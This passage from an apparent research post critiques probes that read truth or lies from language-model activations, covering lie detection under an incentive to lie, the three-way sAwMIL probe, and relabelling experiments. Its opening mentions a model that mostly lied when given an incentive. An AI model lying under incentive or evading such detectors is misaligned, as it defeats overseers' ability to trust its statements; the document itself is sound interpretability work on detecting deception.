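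A detector could also get a high score by detecting the incentive in the prompt, since the model mostly lied when it had one. As with a test set that has too few negated statements, the remedy is balance, here equal numbers of honest and dishonest replies both with and without the incentive. The model gave only six honest replies when it had an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 82 ± 5% of them correctly, mass-mean probing all of them, CCS 77 ± 22% and logistic regression 62 ± 17%. A detector that only picked up the incentive should have scored below 50%, so these results are mildly reassuring, but with six replies, each one changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

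### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to two-way probes on three grounds. These probes rely on the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. They use human labels as a stand-in for the model's knowledge, although a model may have learned nothing about, for example, the city of Bissau. Most of them use only the last token, where the relevant information may no longer be available.

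Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), uses every token of a statement. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, so most of the tokens are irrelevant. The researchers first fit a linear classifier to whole statements, then use it to pick out the highest-scoring tokens from the part where the claim is complete, and finally train an ordinary linear classifier on individual tokens. They do this once each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combine the three scores into probabilities. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses held-back statements to set thresholds so that the probe's set of possible labels contains the right one with a chosen probability, and which allows the probe to abstain.

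They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. These are sAwMIL's averages without abstention:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
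| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The first row shows why holding out topics matters. A probe trained on cities is nearly perfect on new cities but much weaker on anything else. Allowing sAwMIL to abstain raises the average on new topics for probes trained on cities from 0.63 to 0.82, but the higher figure excludes the statements it left unclassified. Even the lower figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the best layer for each combination of model and dataset. The figures also combine affirmative and negated statements, so they don't show which kind caused more errors.

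sAwMIL transferred to new topics better than the two-way probes, including TTPD. Those probes often put invented cities among the true or false statements with high confidence. This is a fair criticism of using them on arbitrary text, but it isn't evidence that TTPD misreads negation, since its designers never meant it to recognise a third class. In a steering test, moving activations along TTPD's direction changed the probability of correct endings, relative to random ones, almost as much as moving them along sAwMIL's did (0.411 and 0.439 on a standardised scale). The figure for mass-mean probing was 0.155.

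### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their evidence is that the directions for "true" and "false" have a cosine similarity well above −1, especially in sAwMIL. I think this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each direction separates one class from the other two.

Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 3). True and false are perfectly symmetrical here. If we subtract the average of the other two classes from each, we get

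$$d_{\text{true}}=(1,0)-(-0.5,\,1.5)=(1.5,\,-1.5)$$

$$d_{\text{false}}=(-1,0)-(0.5,\,1.5)=(-1.5,\,-1.5)$$

These directions are at right angles. If the "neither" statements were at (0, 0) instead, the directions would be exact opposites. So the cosine depends on where the third class is, even when the relationship between true and false stays the same. sAwMIL doesn't use averages, but its classifiers also compare one class against the other two.

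sAwMIL's directions also have to separate the informative tokens from the earlier ones. That task is the same for "true" and "false", which would make the two directions more alike. It may be why they are less opposed than those of a simpler three-way probe that reads only the last token. The finding does support having a third answer. It doesn't refute a truth direction like $t_G$.

The third signal is also ambiguous, because all the "neither" statements contain invented names. A probe could detect an unfamiliar name without assessing the claim. Testing it on statements about familiar cities that the model has no way to judge would help show which it is doing.

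### Changing the definition of "true"

A probe's boundary depends on what its designers count as true, but a reliable boundary shouldn't move much when they reclassify a marginal case. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sAwMIL probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained the probes with one other kind of statement relabelled as true, keeping the models' activations the same.

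One kind was invented statements like the one about Staakess. Another was fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". As a control, they used random vectors with the same average and variance as real activations. The table gives the share of true statements on which the probe changed its verdict:

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
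| Invented statements | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

(The published counts for fiction and definitions imply 9.0%, not 8.2%.)

In the results for invented definitions, the probes accepted 6,915 true definitions before retraining, counting each model separately. After retraining with a broader idea of truth, they rejected 3,233 of these, or 47%. In many models, the new truth direction was nearly at right angles to the old one.

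Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Models are trained on a lot of text about fictional places, so fiction forms its own cluster, far from factual statements. A boundary can include that cluster without moving much elsewhere. Invented statements lie close to both true and false ones, so a flat boundary can't include them without cutting through the true statements. The measured distances between activations fit this account.

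The number of relabelled statements may explain part of the difference between topics. Invented statements made up about 59% of the enlarged "true" class for definitions, compared with 39% for cities and 25% for medicines. But fiction made up half of that class for definitions and changed far fewer verdicts, so the number of relabelled statements can't be the only cause.

I'm less convinced by the researchers' claim that the changes reveal a weakness in how the models represent truth. Relabelling thousands of invented statements gives the probe a different task, and a good solution to that task may need a different direction. The results for random vectors support this, since the vectors have no meaning and still changed more verdicts than fiction did for cities and medicines. For negation, a more informative test would keep the labels correct and vary the proportion of negated statements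 in the probe's training data. If the verdict on "Paris is not in Japan" changed as that proportion went from 10% to 50%, we would know that it depended on the mix of negated and other statements.
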